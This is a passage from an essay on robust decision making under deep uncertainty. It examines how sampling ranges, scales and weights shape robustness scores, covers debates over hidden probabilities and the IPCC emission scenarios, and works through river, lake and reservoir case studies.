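Small changes to the ranges can therefore have large effects. If an analyst makes each of ten ranges 10% wider, the box becomes 2.6 times as large (1.1 to the tenth power), and 61% of the runs fall outside the old box. If a strategy succeeds everywhere in the old box and fails everywhere outside it, its robustness score falls from 100% to 39%. With 30 inputs, the score would fall to 6%. Experts who set plausible ranges can easily disagree by 10%.

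Engineers have the same difficulty when they test whether a control system, such as an autopilot, will still work if the real machine differs from their model of it. Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007), in *A Statistical Theory for the Analysis of Uncertain Systems*, call the problem the *surface effect*. If engineers sample evenly from a ball of possible errors in 50 dimensions, 99.5% of the samples land in the outer tenth of the radius. The result then depends almost entirely on the largest errors, and a tiny change in the assumed maximum can change it from good to bad.

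Chen and colleagues suggest sampling the size of the error evenly and choosing its direction separately, so that only a tenth of the samples land in the outer tenth. They argue that small errors are more likely than large ones because engineers try to keep modelling errors small. Their remedy for the surface effect thus relies on a belief about likelihood, which sampling evenly was supposed to avoid.

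The analyst must also choose how finely to divide an input. Dividing it into more parts can make a model look more realistic, but it can also remove almost all the runs that would have worried a planner, because high and low values often cancel when the parts are added. Suppose an analyst replaces D with the sum of ten separate research problems, each requiring between 0.2 and 1.2 orders of magnitude. D still ranges from 2 to 12, and the share of runs in which the milestone arrives within five years falls only slightly, from 42.5% to 40%. But the share in which it arrives within two years falls from 6.7% to about one run in 59,000.

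### What survives a change of scale

An exploratory modeller can accept this arithmetic and reply that it concerns only shares of runs, which exploratory modelling doesn't need. Changing from g to 1/g changes how densely the runs cover each part of the range, but it doesn't add or remove any possible combination of inputs. T still goes from 1 to 24 years, and the dividing line D = 5g is the same line when written as D × (1/g) = 5.

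This answers the objection about scale well, but only partly answers the one about ranges. If a run shows that something can happen, widening the ranges doesn't change that. A claim about every run stays true when the analyst narrows the ranges, but may fail when they widen them. For example, with D limited to 12, the milestone never takes more than 24 years, but with D up to 22 it can take 44.

The scale can also determine what an analyst discovers, because every ensemble is finite. If an analyst samples compute evenly, 90% of the runs have a D above 11. An ensemble of 1,000 runs would more likely than not contain no early milestone, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that one was impossible. A deliberate search for early milestones would solve this coverage problem.

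### Counting runs without reporting a share

Exploratory studies often count runs even when they don't report probabilities. The counting is explicit in robustness scores, as in the Colorado River study, but less visible in two other common steps.

The choice of range and scale can change which input ranks as most important, and so which one an analyst would choose to research further. A standard measure of importance is the share of the output's variance that an input explains by itself, meaning the share by which the variance would fall, on average, if the input's true value were known. In the timeline model with the original ranges, D and g each explain about 46% of the variance of T, and the rest comes from their interaction. If the top of D's range is 10, g leads by 50% to 43%. If it is 22, D leads by 52% to 39%. Keeping the original ranges but sampling 1/g evenly also puts D ahead,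 by 55% to 39%.

*Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke, 2017) studies rankings of input importance when analysts can't settle on one distribution. It cites a test on the WARM model in which uncertainty about the input distributions changed which inputs ranked as most important in 22% of cases. It also notes that researchers had used nineteen different distributions for climate sensitivity within ten years.

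They illustrate the problem with a standard test function that contains the term sin(x₁) × x₃⁴. If x₁ runs from −π to π, its sine is positive as often as negative, so the effects of x₃ cancel out and it has no average effect of its own. Restricting x₁ to the range from 0 to π, where the sine is never negative, gives x₃ an average effect. Changing the range of one input can make a different input look important. The direction of an effect is more reliable. Borgonovo and colleagues show that if the output always rises with an input, as T does with D, the average effect has the same direction under every distribution.

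The other step is scenario discovery, whose algorithms look for regions where a large share of runs fail. For example, the government programme that needs five years to prepare fails if the milestone is early. An analyst might look for the widest range of D, starting from 2, in which at least 70% of runs fail. That range extends to about 7.5 if g is sampled evenly, but only to about 4.6 if 1/g is sampled evenly. A planner given the first range would worry about many futures that the second leaves out.

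Raising the upper limit of D to 22 would not move either boundary, because the rule counts only the runs inside the region it is testing. The scale chosen for g does matter, because g varies within that region. With two inputs, the analyst could avoid the problem by plotting the runs and drawing the line D = 5g, but analysts use an algorithm because nobody can see the line when there are 30 inputs. They can still check how much the algorithm's answer depends on the scale by reweighting the finished runs to match a different scale and repeating the search.

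## Whether a fraction of runs can avoid being a probability

Exploratory modellers who report that the government's five-year programme succeeds in 57.5% of runs usually deny that it has a 57.5% chance of success. Whether they can consistently deny this depends on how they use the number.

### Run counts and expected utility

Decision theorists often rank strategies by *expected utility*, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability and added up. Suppose a study has N runs. Let uᵢ be 1 if a strategy succeeds in run i and 0 if it fails, and let pᵢ be the probability of that run. Then

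robustness score = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N)/N

expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + p_N u_N.

If every pᵢ is 1/N, the two lines are the same. Ranking strategies by the fraction of runs in which they succeed therefore gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility, where every run is assigned the same probability and utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta noted this equivalence in 1972, in a paper that Mogensen and Thorstad treat as a classic source on robustness. They studied plans in which the first decision closes off some later options, as when a company buys a site too small for a second factory. They scored a first decision by the share of acceptable long-term plans that it leaves open, so a decision that leaves open six of ten acceptable plans scores 0.6. They pointed out that if acceptable results are worth 1 and all others 0, this amounts to the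 *Laplace criterion*, which gives every possibility the same probability.

The utilities in this equivalence can be as questionable as the probabilities. A programme that finishes a day too late counts as a failure, just like one that finishes four years too late. If the damage grows with the delay, a strategy that fails more often may still be better if its delays are shorter.

Despite the equivalence, an analyst can report a robustness score as a fact about the input ranges without believing the runs are equally likely. Similarly, if a chest of coins is buried somewhere in a county, a surveyor can report that one district covers 30% of the county's land without having any view about where the chest is. But a treasure hunter who always searches the larger of two districts is acting as if every hectare were equally likely to hide it. Likewise, once somebody chooses a strategy because its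 score is higher, the equal weights have influenced a decision, and somebody should defend them.

### Counting distributions instead of futures

Martin Starr proposed a different kind of count in 1966. Starr thought the Laplace criterion relied too heavily on one set of probabilities. Under Starr's *domain criterion*, the decision maker considers every possible way of assigning probabilities to the futures, finds the best strategy under each, and chooses the strategy that is best under the largest share of those assignments. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, later papers on RDM present its standard of choice as inspired by Starr's.

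The two criteria can disagree. Return to the government's choice between the standard programme and the faster one, and add a partial upgrade that costs $20 million and reduces the loss from an early milestone from $100 million to $45 million. If p is the chance of an early milestone, the expected costs in millions of dollars are

standard: 100p; partial upgrade: 20 + 45p; faster: 45.

The standard programme is cheapest when p is below 36%, the upgrade when p is between 36% and 56%, and the faster programme when p is above 56%. Starr's criterion selects the faster programme because it is cheapest over the largest part of the range from 0 to 100%. The Laplace criterion sets p at 50%, where the three options cost $50 million, $42.5 million and $45 million respectively, so it selects the upgrade.

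Savage's work contains an objection to counting distributions this way. If the even spread over p is itself a probability distribution, the decision maker can average over it and get 50%. They therefore think an early milestone is 50% likely and should choose the upgrade after all. Anyone who wants to keep Starr's answer has to explain what the even spread is, if it isn't a probability distribution.

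### The charge of smuggled probability

Mogensen and Thorstad apply this objection to RDM. Robustness is attractive because a plan that is best under somebody's best guess may be disastrous under other distributions that the evidence also allows. But almost every plan does badly under *some* such distribution, so this counts against a plan only if it does badly under more of them than its rivals do. There are usually infinitely many distributions, so the analyst needs a way to measure the size of the set under which each plan does badly. If that measure is a probability, then by Savage's argument it turns into the single distribution that RDM's defenders said nobody has.

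Mogensen and Thorstad offer the defenders a reply. A measure is a probability only if it applies to a *sample space*, which is a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. A set of distributions that represents imprecise beliefs need not be a sample space. The philosopher James Joyce argues that the right response to incomplete evidence is often to hold incomplete opinions. On this view, the whole set is the correct response to the evidence, and no single distribution in it is the true one. So if a plan does well under 70% of the set, this 70% is not the chance that the true distribution favours the plan.

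They also interpret the count by comparing the set to a committee in which each distribution has a vote. Under Starr's criterion, each member votes only for its favourite plan. RDM is closer to *approval voting*, in which each member votes for every plan it considers good enough. Approval voting avoids splitting the vote between similar plans. Suppose 60% of the committee prefers a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% prefers the tax alone. If the ballot has two versions of the subsidy and each member has one vote, the 60% may split evenly between them, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, the 60% can vote for both versions.

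The result depends on what counts as good enough. If the government accepts an expected cost of up to $50 million, the faster programme gets every vote, because it always costs $45 million. If the limit is $42 million, it gets none, and the partial upgrade wins. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the RDM literature on how small a regret must be to count as small. The committee also needs a rule for allocating seats. Spreading seats evenly over p gives the distributions between 0 and 10% as many seats as those between 50% and 60%, but spreading them evenly over another scale would not.

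Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this defence will persuade. RDM's developers often write that the likelihoods are *unknown*, which suggests that a correct distribution exists but nobody can identify it. If one does exist, the set is a sample space after all.

The defence also fails for most RDM studies, which count futures rather than distributions. Exactly one future will happen, so a set of futures is clearly a sample space. Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge of covertly using probabilities "harder to evade" here. Their argument doesn't rule out using the fraction only to measure a region, without choosing a strategy. It is a serious problem for anyone who ranks strategies by the fraction of futures in which they succeed and claims that the ranking involves no weights.

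RDM's developers can reply that they don't need such a ranking. Lempert and others wrote in 2006 that the method "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. This reply works for a study that reports the conditions in which a plan fails, but not for the Colorado River study's rankings of water users, which changed with the choice of scenarios.

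### Ben-Haim's reply

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argues that someone can prefer robust options without using any probabilities. In *Uncertainty, Probability and Robust Preferences* (2011), he imagines a decision maker who chooses option B because it is more robust than option C. A uniform distribution would justify the choice, but so would any of the infinitely many other distributions under which B is more likely to succeed. The choice therefore doesn't show that the decision maker assumes a uniform distribution.

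This is correct for a single choice, but not for a general rule of counting runs. If the rectangle of D and g is cut into 100 pieces of equal area, and each of 100 strategies succeeds in a different piece and nowhere else, counting evenly spread runs ranks all 100 equally. The only probabilities that agree with this ranking give each piece 1%, and cutting the rectangle more finely leaves only the uniform distribution. A particular ranking may still hold under many other distributions, as Ben-Haim points out, and the analyst can check this by reweighting the runs.

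Ben-Haim next considers whether the decision maker must at least believe that the true distribution favours B. Ben-Haim suggests it would be enough to think this more likely than not, or to think it more likely than not that this is more likely than not, and so on. No particular belief in this endless series is necessary.

But these weaker beliefs don't always support B. Suppose the decision maker is 60% sure of a distribution under which B succeeds 51% of the time and C 50%. They give the other 40% to a distribution under which B succeeds 10% of the time and C 90%. The true distribution probably favours B, yet B has only a 35% chance of success overall, against 66% for C. Ben-Haim accepts that beliefs further along the series may give weaker support.

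Finally, Ben-Haim argues, as common sense rather than proof, that people with no probabilities still have to decide, and that choosing the more robust option is more sensible than being paralysed. This is a reasonable defence of robustness in general, but it doesn't establish which option is more robust. A rival to the five-year programme that works whenever D is at least 5, however fast progress is, scores 70% whether the analyst samples g or 1/g evenly. The five-year programme scores 57.5% if the analyst samples g evenly and 74% if the analyst samples 1/g evenly. Which option scores higher therefore depends on the scale, and the need to decide gives no reason to prefer one scale to the other.

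### Measures that count no runs

Ben-Haim's argument works better for the two measures the essay discusses, because neither depends on the fraction of runs that succeed. A *worst-case* measure rates a strategy by its result in the worst future considered. In the timeline model, the earliest possible milestone is one year away, and adding runs elsewhere in the rectangle can't change that. The analyst still has to find the worst case, though, and the ensemble of seven runs missed it, because its earliest milestone was 2.3 years away.

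*Info-gap* analysis finds how large a set of possibilities can be without including any result worse than the decision maker would accept. One way to build such sets is to start from best estimates and let the inputs move away from them. With estimates of D = 7 and g = 1.25, the milestone is 5.6 years away. If both inputs move 8.6% of the way towards the ends of their ranges that bring the milestone closer, D is 6.57, g is 1.31, and only five years remain. The five-year programme's robustness is therefore 8.6%, on a scale where 100% would mean that it works for every value in the ranges.

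This percentage depends on judgments about the inputs, though that doesn't make it a probability. If the best estimate of D were 8 instead of 7, the robustness would roughly double, to 18%. The analyst also chose to vary D and g together.

Minimax regret doesn't count runs either, since it compares only each strategy's largest regret. Average regret does count them, because it gives every run equal weight. So does a percentile, such as the regret that a strategy exceeds in only 10% of runs.

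Measures that avoid counts can miss how a policy performs between the extremes. Mogensen and Thorstad imagine two tax policies that perform about equally well when markets work perfectly and about equally badly when markets work terribly, but one does much better in between. A rule based only on the extremes may rank the policies as equal, or even favor the other one for a tiny advantage at an extreme. Most people would call the policy that does better in between more robust, and a measure has to give some weight to the middle futures to capture that judgment.

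### The emission scenarios of 2000

A dispute among climate scientists shows what can happen when experts publish scenarios without likelihoods. In 2000 the IPCC released 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, all of which assumed no policies to limit climate change. In one extreme scenario, a "fossil intensive" world, carbon dioxide rose to roughly three times its pre-industrial level. The IPCC presented scenarios as a way to think about systems that are inherently unpredictable or poorly understood. It did not identify a most likely scenario or assign probabilities. The next year, its Third Assessment Report projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, again without giving a likelihood for any part of the range. Webster and colleagues later called this a shortcoming, because the IPCC had encouraged its authors to quantify uncertainty wherever they could.

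The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, May 2001), arguing that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Readers without probabilities can still combine each emission scenario with several values of climate sensitivity and count how many combinations exceed some level of warming, but Schneider showed that the resulting fraction depends on which combinations they include.

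Suppose three emission scenarios produce 2, 3 and 4°C of warming at a medium climate sensitivity, and that a low sensitivity reduces each figure by 40% while a high one raises it by 40%. Three of the nine combinations (33%) exceed 3.5°C. If another team of modellers adds a scenario that produces 3.8°C at medium sensitivity, the fraction rises to five of twelve (42%), although nobody has learned anything new about emissions or the climate.

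Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, proposed that experts state their own probabilities. He conceded that probabilities about future events are always partly subjective, which raises the question of whose to use. But policymakers deciding which risks are acceptable need to know how likely the outcomes are as well as what can happen. Schneider also worried that advocates would pick whichever outcome suited them and present it as the truth.

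Arnulf Grubler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the emission scenarios, replied in July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC listed them, Lempert and others as doubting that probability distributions properly represent this kind of uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues saw some use for distributions of future emissions, for example in showing when a scenario departs sharply from past trends. But they thought decision makers might have good reason to expect the 21st century to differ from the 20th.

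Two weeks after that reply, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper supplied the missing probabilities in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*. They quoted the IPCC's statement that no scenario was the most likely, and wrote that they "therefore assume all 35 emissions scenarios to be equally likely" (they used 35 of the 40). They combined each scenario with 25 values of climate sensitivity and five values each for the carbon cycle, the effect of airborne particles and the mixing of heat into the ocean. This required 109,375 runs of a simple climate model (35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5). The resulting 90% interval for warming was 1.7 to 4.9°C, with a 1.7% chance of less than 1.4°C and a 0.6% chance of more than 5.8°C.

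The "therefore" is a large step, because declining to say which scenario is most likely is different from saying that all are equally likely. Giving each scenario equal weight also doesn't spread the weight evenly over emissions. Wigley and Raper show that the scenarios clustered at some levels of *radiative forcing* (the extra heat that the emissions trap), so those levels counted for more.

They tested how much the choice of distribution for climate sensitivity mattered. Replacing a uniform distribution with a skewed one lowered the 95th percentile of warming only from 4.95 to 4.71°C. They did no such test for the emission scenarios, which contributed about as much uncertainty as climate sensitivity. They acknowledged that the assumption of equal likelihood needed further investigation, and gave reasons to think that the highest scenarios might overstate future warming. For instance, governments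 might cut ozone pollution to protect public health, which would also reduce warming.

On the day the paper appeared, the *Independent* reported it under the headline *Catastrophic climate change '90% certain'*. In the opening sentence, Connor (2001) wrote that the world was "90 per cent certain" to experience potentially catastrophic warming. Neither the headline nor that sentence mentions the equal weights or the assumption that governments would adopt no climate policy.

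Wigley and Raper sampled the scenarios, and so did Dessai and Hulme in *Climatic implications of revised IPCC emissions scenarios, the Kyoto Protocol*, a Monte Carlo study of climate policy. The scenarios' developers had called them "equally sound", which made equal weights look natural. Schneider was right that people would supply the missing weights themselves, but Grubler and Nakicenovic could fairly answer that this didn't make the weights anyone's considered judgment. Webster and colleagues instead put probability distributions on the inputs of an emissions model, which at least gave critics something specific to dispute.

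### How readers use forecasts without weights

Experiments provide some evidence of how readers respond to several forecasts without weights. In *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025) asked people recruited online to decide whether to send blankets to protect alpacas in Peru from freezing nights. Blankets cost $1,000 a night, and failing to send them before a freezing night cost $5,000, so sending them made sense when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Participants first made decisions from single forecasts, then saw several at once from agencies that the instructions described as reliable.

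In the first experiment, 80 people saw seven evenly spaced forecasts as separate curves. Another 76 saw a *p-box*, a shaded region that shows only the outer limits of the forecasts. The researchers estimated how much weight each group put on the most optimistic forecast relative to the most pessimistic one. They expected a weight of about 0.5 from people who averaged the separate curves, but found 0.26 for the curves and 0.23 for the p-box. In one set of seven forecasts, the chance of freezing ranged from 6% to 41% and averaged 19%. Someone using a weight of 0.26 would act as if the chance were about 32%.

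The second experiment kept the same outer limits but placed 19 forecasts near one end and a single forecast at the other. The weight on the most optimistic forecast was 0.14 when the cluster was at the cold end and 0.64 when it was at the warm end. Many participants said they had followed the majority or the average. If they had averaged the cluster and ignored the outlier, the weights would have been about 0.17 and 0.85, so they still paid some attention to a lone pessimistic forecast.

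A third experiment, with 99 people, compared the description "reliable" with "equally reliable". It found almost no difference, although its margin of error was wide enough to include a moderate one. Sarma and colleagues also cite a similar study by Padilla and others, in which people who saw several forecasts predicted a trend between the median and the worst case.

Given these results, it is risky to plot every run of an exploratory ensemble as a curve. Readers may treat a cluster of curves as a sign of what is likely, but the analyst's sampling design determines where the curves cluster. However, when the forecasts were evenly spaced, participants were more cautious than they would have been if they had followed the Laplace criterion, which gives every forecast equal weight.

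The experiments are weaker evidence about robustness scores. Each curve was a complete probability forecast from an agency, whereas a run is one combination of assumptions. The participants were members of the public, not planners, and none of them saw a statement such as "the programme succeeded in 57.5% of runs". The experiments therefore did not test whether readers would take such a percentage for a probability, though this is plausible, and the newspaper headline shows how easily conditions get left out.

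### Wordings that keep the two apart

A disclaimer elsewhere in a study may not be enough, since Wigley and Raper read the IPCC's refusal to give likelihoods and assigned equal likelihoods anyway. Putting the condition in the same sentence as the number is safer. The IPCC did this in 2007, when it reported warming separately for each emission scenario and told readers to treat the ranges as "conditional on a specific emission scenario".

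The IPCC explained that these ranges covered only how the climate would respond, not which emissions people would choose. A reader who wants one overall range therefore has to weight the emissions scenarios explicitly.

The same approach works for the timeline model:

| Wording that invites a misreading | Safer wording |
|---|---|
| "The programme has a 57.5% chance of success." | "The programme succeeded in 575 of the 1,000 combinations we tested. We spread them evenly over the ranges and did not judge how likely they are. Sampling 1/g evenly instead of g would raise the share to 74%." |
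| "The programme works in most futures." | "The programme works if D is more than five times g." |
| "The chance of an early milestone is between 24% and 61%." | "The chance of an early milestone is 61% for someone who is 80% sure that D is below 7, and 24% for someone who is 80% sure that it is above 7." |
| "Warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C is 90% certain." | "If the 35 emission scenarios are equally likely and governments adopt no climate policy, there is a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C." |

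Graphs need the same care, because a smooth curve drawn through a set of runs looks like a probability distribution. When the IPCC fitted such curves to results from a collection of climate models, it warned that they "should not be regarded as PDFs" (probability density functions). An exploratory modeller can label the vertical axis "share of runs tested" and state the sampling ranges beside it.

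## Whether the choice changes which strategy wins

The wording of a robustness score matters less if the same strategy wins however the analyst places or weights the runs. Several teams have tested this, mostly with models of rivers and reservoirs, by changing the sampling assumptions and comparing which strategy came out best. The results differ between studies, and even between neighbouring areas in the same study. They depend largely on where in the input space each strategy succeeds.

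### When a ranking can change

Suppose two strategies, A and B, each either succeed or fail in every run. Runs in which both succeed add equally to the two scores, and runs in which both fail add nothing to either. Only the other runs affect which score is higher:

score of A − score of B = weight of runs where only A succeeds − weight of runs where only B succeeds.

If strategy B never succeeds in a run where strategy A fails, A scores at least as high as B under any weights. For example, a government programme that needs four years to prepare for the milestone succeeds in every run where a five-year programme succeeds. But if each strategy succeeds in some runs where the other fails, either can score higher, depending on the weights.

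The timeline model has such a pair in the five-year programme, which works when D is more than 5g, and the rival described earlier, which works when D is at least 5. With even sampling, the rival alone succeeds in 16.7% of runs, all with g above 1, and the five-year programme alone succeeds in 4.2%, all with g below 1. The rival therefore leads by 12.5 percentage points. Someone who is more than two-thirds sure that g is below 1, and otherwise treats the values as equally likely, should rank the five-year programme first.

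### Levees on the Po River

Ciullo and colleagues found both kinds of ranking in their study of a 115 km stretch of the Po with 52 levee sections. They treated the water level at which each section breaks as deeply uncertain, because levees can fail in ways that engineers' models leave out. In January 2014, for example, a levee on the Secchia, a tributary, failed in a minor flood because animals had burrowed into it.

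The team simulated floods with a 0.2% chance in any year, more than the levees are designed to withstand. They used 4,500 runs and spread each levee section's breaking level evenly from the top of the levee to two metres below it. Five protected areas flooded. For the seven sections that mattered most, the team compared three options: raising the levee by up to a metre, strengthening it so that water can flow over the top without breaking it, and doing nothing.

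A measure succeeds in a run if the damage in an area stays below a threshold. The team set each area's threshold at the level that damage exceeds in a quarter of runs with no measure in place, so doing nothing succeeds in about 75% of runs in every area. They then reweighted the finished runs to match 15 beliefs about the levees. Each belief is a bell curve centred between 0.6 and 1.3 metres below the top of the levee, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres.

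| Area | Strengthening, even sampling | Raising, even sampling | Doing nothing, even sampling | Ranked first under the 15 beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross_seccB, upstream | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.74 | Strengthening, under all 15 |
| Ogli_mincB, on the opposite bank | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Raising, under all 15 |
| Cross_seccC, downstream | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.74 | Raising, under all 15 |
| Ogli_mincC, downstream | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.74 | Raising if the levees are weak, doing nothing if they are stronger |
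| Secc_panaA, downstream | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 | Raising if the levees are weak, doing nothing if they are stronger |

In the upstream area, strengthening the levees succeeded in essentially every run, so no weights could rank another measure above it. The three measures ranked in the same order under every belief. In the last two areas, raising the levees and doing nothing were only 0.02 apart and did best in different conditions, so the winner depended on how strong people believe the levees are.

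In the area on the opposite bank, strengthening led by 0.06 under even sampling but came first under none of the 15 beliefs, which surprised the team. A robustness score is an average over runs, so if raising beats strengthening under each of the 15 beliefs, it also does so under any mixture of them. Strengthening's lead under even sampling must therefore come from conditions that are rare under all 15 beliefs. Under even sampling, 65% of each section's breaking levels fall outside the band from 0.6 to 1.3 metres below the top, compared with only 24% under a belief centred on the middle of that band.

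Strengthening may be the wrong choice for that area, depending on whether those conditions are realistic. The 15 beliefs don't show whether they are, because the team chose them for simplicity and wrote that real ones should come from experts. All 15 also have the same shape and width. An engineer who knew little about the levees might hold a much wider distribution, under which strengthening could rank first again.

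The reweighted scores may also be noisy. Weighting by a belief of this kind about one levee section makes the 4,500 runs about as informative as 2,400 equally weighted ones. Weighting by beliefs about seven independent sections reduces that to about 54 runs, and using beliefs about all 52 would leave almost no information. With 54 effective runs, a score near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.06, as large as the lead that strengthening lost. Some of that error cancels if the measures are compared on the same inputs.

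The Po rankings are also for single areas and count only damage to homes, not the cost of the work. Strengthening levees reduced total damage the most, but a levee that holds sends more water elsewhere, so strengthening made several downstream areas worse off and could flood one that had been dry. A planner responsible for the whole river would have to weigh one area's losses against another's, and could not work out how to do that from a belief about the levels at which levees break.

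### Thousands of strategies for one lake

Rankings were much more stable in the Lake Problem, a standard test case in which a town decides each year for a century how much pollution to release into a lake. The lake's condition changes abruptly once pollution passes a threshold. McPhail and colleagues compared 4,611 pollution strategies by the highest phosphorus level, the share of time that pollution stays below the threshold, and the economic benefit. Five inputs were uncertain, including how quickly the lake removes pollution naturally.

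The team created 18,000 futures, grouped into 300 sets of 20 to 100, and chose the futures in each set in one of three ways. Some sets covered the input ranges evenly. Others clustered around four very different futures, much as climate studies run many models for each of a few emission pathways. The rest ranged from the worst combinations of inputs to the best. For each set, the team calculated robustness in 11 ways, including the worst case, the average and the share of futures with an acceptable result.

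The scores often differed by more than 10% between placements. The even-coverage and worst-to-best sets gave the most similar scores because both included good, middling and bad results, while the four clusters could miss some of these. The economic scores changed less than the pollution scores because the economic benefit varies smoothly across futures, while pollution has tipping points. Using more futures per set usually made little difference.

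The team compared rankings using Kendall's tau-b, a statistic that is +1 if every pair of strategies keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses. It was high for most robustness measures. The main exceptions were measures based on the shape of the distribution of results, such as its skewness. Another exception was the best-case measure applied to the share of time below the threshold. Almost every strategy keeps the lake below the threshold all the time in some favourable future, so nearly all of them tie at 100% and tiny differences change the ranking.

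The formula for two strategies may explain why most rankings held. Releasing less pollution improves both environmental measures and reduces the economic benefit, probably in most futures. A stricter strategy and a laxer one will therefore usually keep the same order on any one measure, however the analyst distributes the runs. Stable rankings on each measure don't settle the town's harder decision, which is how much economic benefit to give up for a cleaner lake.

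The top-ranked strategy can change even when tau-b is high. The 4,611 strategies form about 10.6 million pairs. If there are no ties, a tau-b of 0.9 means that 5% of the pairs, about 530,000, change order, and some of those could include the best strategy. McPhail and colleagues warn that their results probably apply only to this case, and suggest repeating the test with fewer strategies.

### Wider ranges

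The lake study used the same plausible ranges for all three placements, but changing the ranges can matter more. McPhail and colleagues describe a 2012 airport-planning study by Kwakkel and others in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but lost to it when the range was wide. Flexibility is presumably worth little if demand stays close to what the planners expected. In a 2019 study of competing businesses, Phadnis similarly found that the best way of making decisions depended on how wide the range of conditions was.

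Reis and Shortridge (2020), in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, varied both the ranges and the distributions of the inputs. They ran RDM four times for a reservoir system in Ethiopia, drawing the climate inputs from a uniform distribution, a normal distribution, and a wider version of each. They did the same for two economic inputs. They judged the reservoirs by how much of farmers' water demand they met and by their net present value, and scored robustness both by regret and by whether results met a target.

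The wider ranges produced lower robustness scores. The choice of distribution could also change which vulnerabilities scenario discovery found in the most robust reservoir. According to Ciullo and colleagues' summary of the results, both the critical inputs and their dangerous ranges changed.

Reis and Shortridge recommend sampling uniformly from extended ranges, although their results show that uniform sampling is one assumption among several and that extended ranges make every plan look less robust. The recommendation makes sense if the purpose is to find failures, because an extended uniform sample has the most runs in extreme conditions. It also covers the inputs that the other three designs would use, so an analyst with enough runs can reweight it to represent any of them. The lower robustness scores do not mean that the reservoir is worse than the analysts thought, since the added futures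 may be unlikely.

### What to monitor

Even if the same strategy wins, a change in its vulnerabilities can alter the plan, because planners who monitor the wrong conditions may respond too late. The Inland Empire water agency's adaptive plan, for instance, depended on checking supply against demand every five years.

Quinn and others tested this for hundreds of holders of water rights in the Upper Colorado River Basin, where people with older rights take their water first. In *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, they measured how much of the variation in each user's shortages came from each uncertain feature of the river's flow. They repeated the analysis with four sets of futures:

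- even samples centred on recent history
- scenarios based on climate projections
- scenarios based on reconstructions of river flow in the distant past
- even samples wide enough to span all of these.

The most influential inputs and the users' robustness rankings differed among the four sets. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported in November 2020 that the distribution of shortages among users and the choice of what to monitor could "vary starkly". The two even samples cover different ranges, so an analyst who has decided to sample evenly still has to choose between them.

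The study ranks water users by how well they cope and does not compare policies. Its results are strong evidence that the sampling design affects which users appear to need help and which warning signs look useful, but weaker evidence that it affects which policy performs best. Quinn and colleagues recommend that planners work with several competing hypotheses, because nobody knows which scenarios are most plausible.

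Reed, a co-author, similarly concludes that because no way of exploring is strictly neutral, exploratory modellers should also try different experimental designs. Reed adds that neighbouring farmers with similar rights can be vulnerable to very different conditions, which helps explain why users' rankings change. If one farmer runs short in long droughts and another in short, severe ones, their ranking depends on how many droughts of each kind the analyst includes.

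Correlation between inputs creates another problem for scenario discovery. If hot futures in an ensemble are always dry, the failing runs may be both hot and dry, and an algorithm can't isolate which condition caused the failures. *Untangling Robust Decision Outcomes Given Correlations in Climatic and Economic Parameters* (2019) tests this problem with a model of dams around Ethiopia's Lake Tana. The researchers set the correlations between temperature and several other inputs at 0, 30, 60 and 90%, then compared the conditions that scenario discovery identified as causing failure. Independent inputs make the causes easier to separate, but they also add combinations that may seldom occur in the real climate.

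### Strategies designed for a chosen set of futures

Reweighting finished runs can change which of the tested strategies wins, but it can't add new strategies. In many studies, a computer searches for strategies that perform well across a set of futures, so the choice of futures affects which strategies are available to compare.

In *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource developments to climate change scenarios*, Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm to search for robust reservoir designs in Tanzania's Rufiji River basin. They ran the search with different groups of climate scenarios, and the designs differed in important ways. Robustness measures often depend heavily on the futures in which a system does badly, so a few unfavourable scenarios can strongly influence the design. Geressu and colleagues point out that this sensitivity matters most when people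 disagree about which climate scenarios deserve confidence. An analyst who expects such disagreement could run a separate search for each view, then test all the designs under every view.

The same dependence appears in mathematical optimisation. *Distributionally robust optimisation* looks for a decision that does well under the worst distribution in a chosen set. In an example about how much stock to order, *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that a decision that is robust for one set of distributions could be less robust, when judged by another set, than the ordinary solution, which makes no allowance for errors in the distribution. Calling a strategy robust therefore gives little information unless the analyst states what it is robust against.

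### Reservoirs on the Colorado River

Recent work applies these methods to the Colorado River, where the rules for sharing water in a shortage and operating the large reservoirs are being renegotiated for the years after 2026. In a dissertation on those negotiations, *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, Bonham (2023) tested policies for Lake Mead in 500 futures and asked how many futures an analyst needs to identify the most robust policies.

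*Subsampling and space-filling metrics to test ensemble size for robustness analysis* (Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues, 2024) drew smaller ensembles from a large one and compared the resulting policy rankings with a baseline. Fewer futures than earlier studies had used were enough to rank the policies accurately, though the number needed depended on the type of objective. The method requires no new simulations. It tests whether an ensemble is large enough but not whether its futures were well chosen, since a smaller sample can closely match a baseline that depends on a questionable choice of futures.

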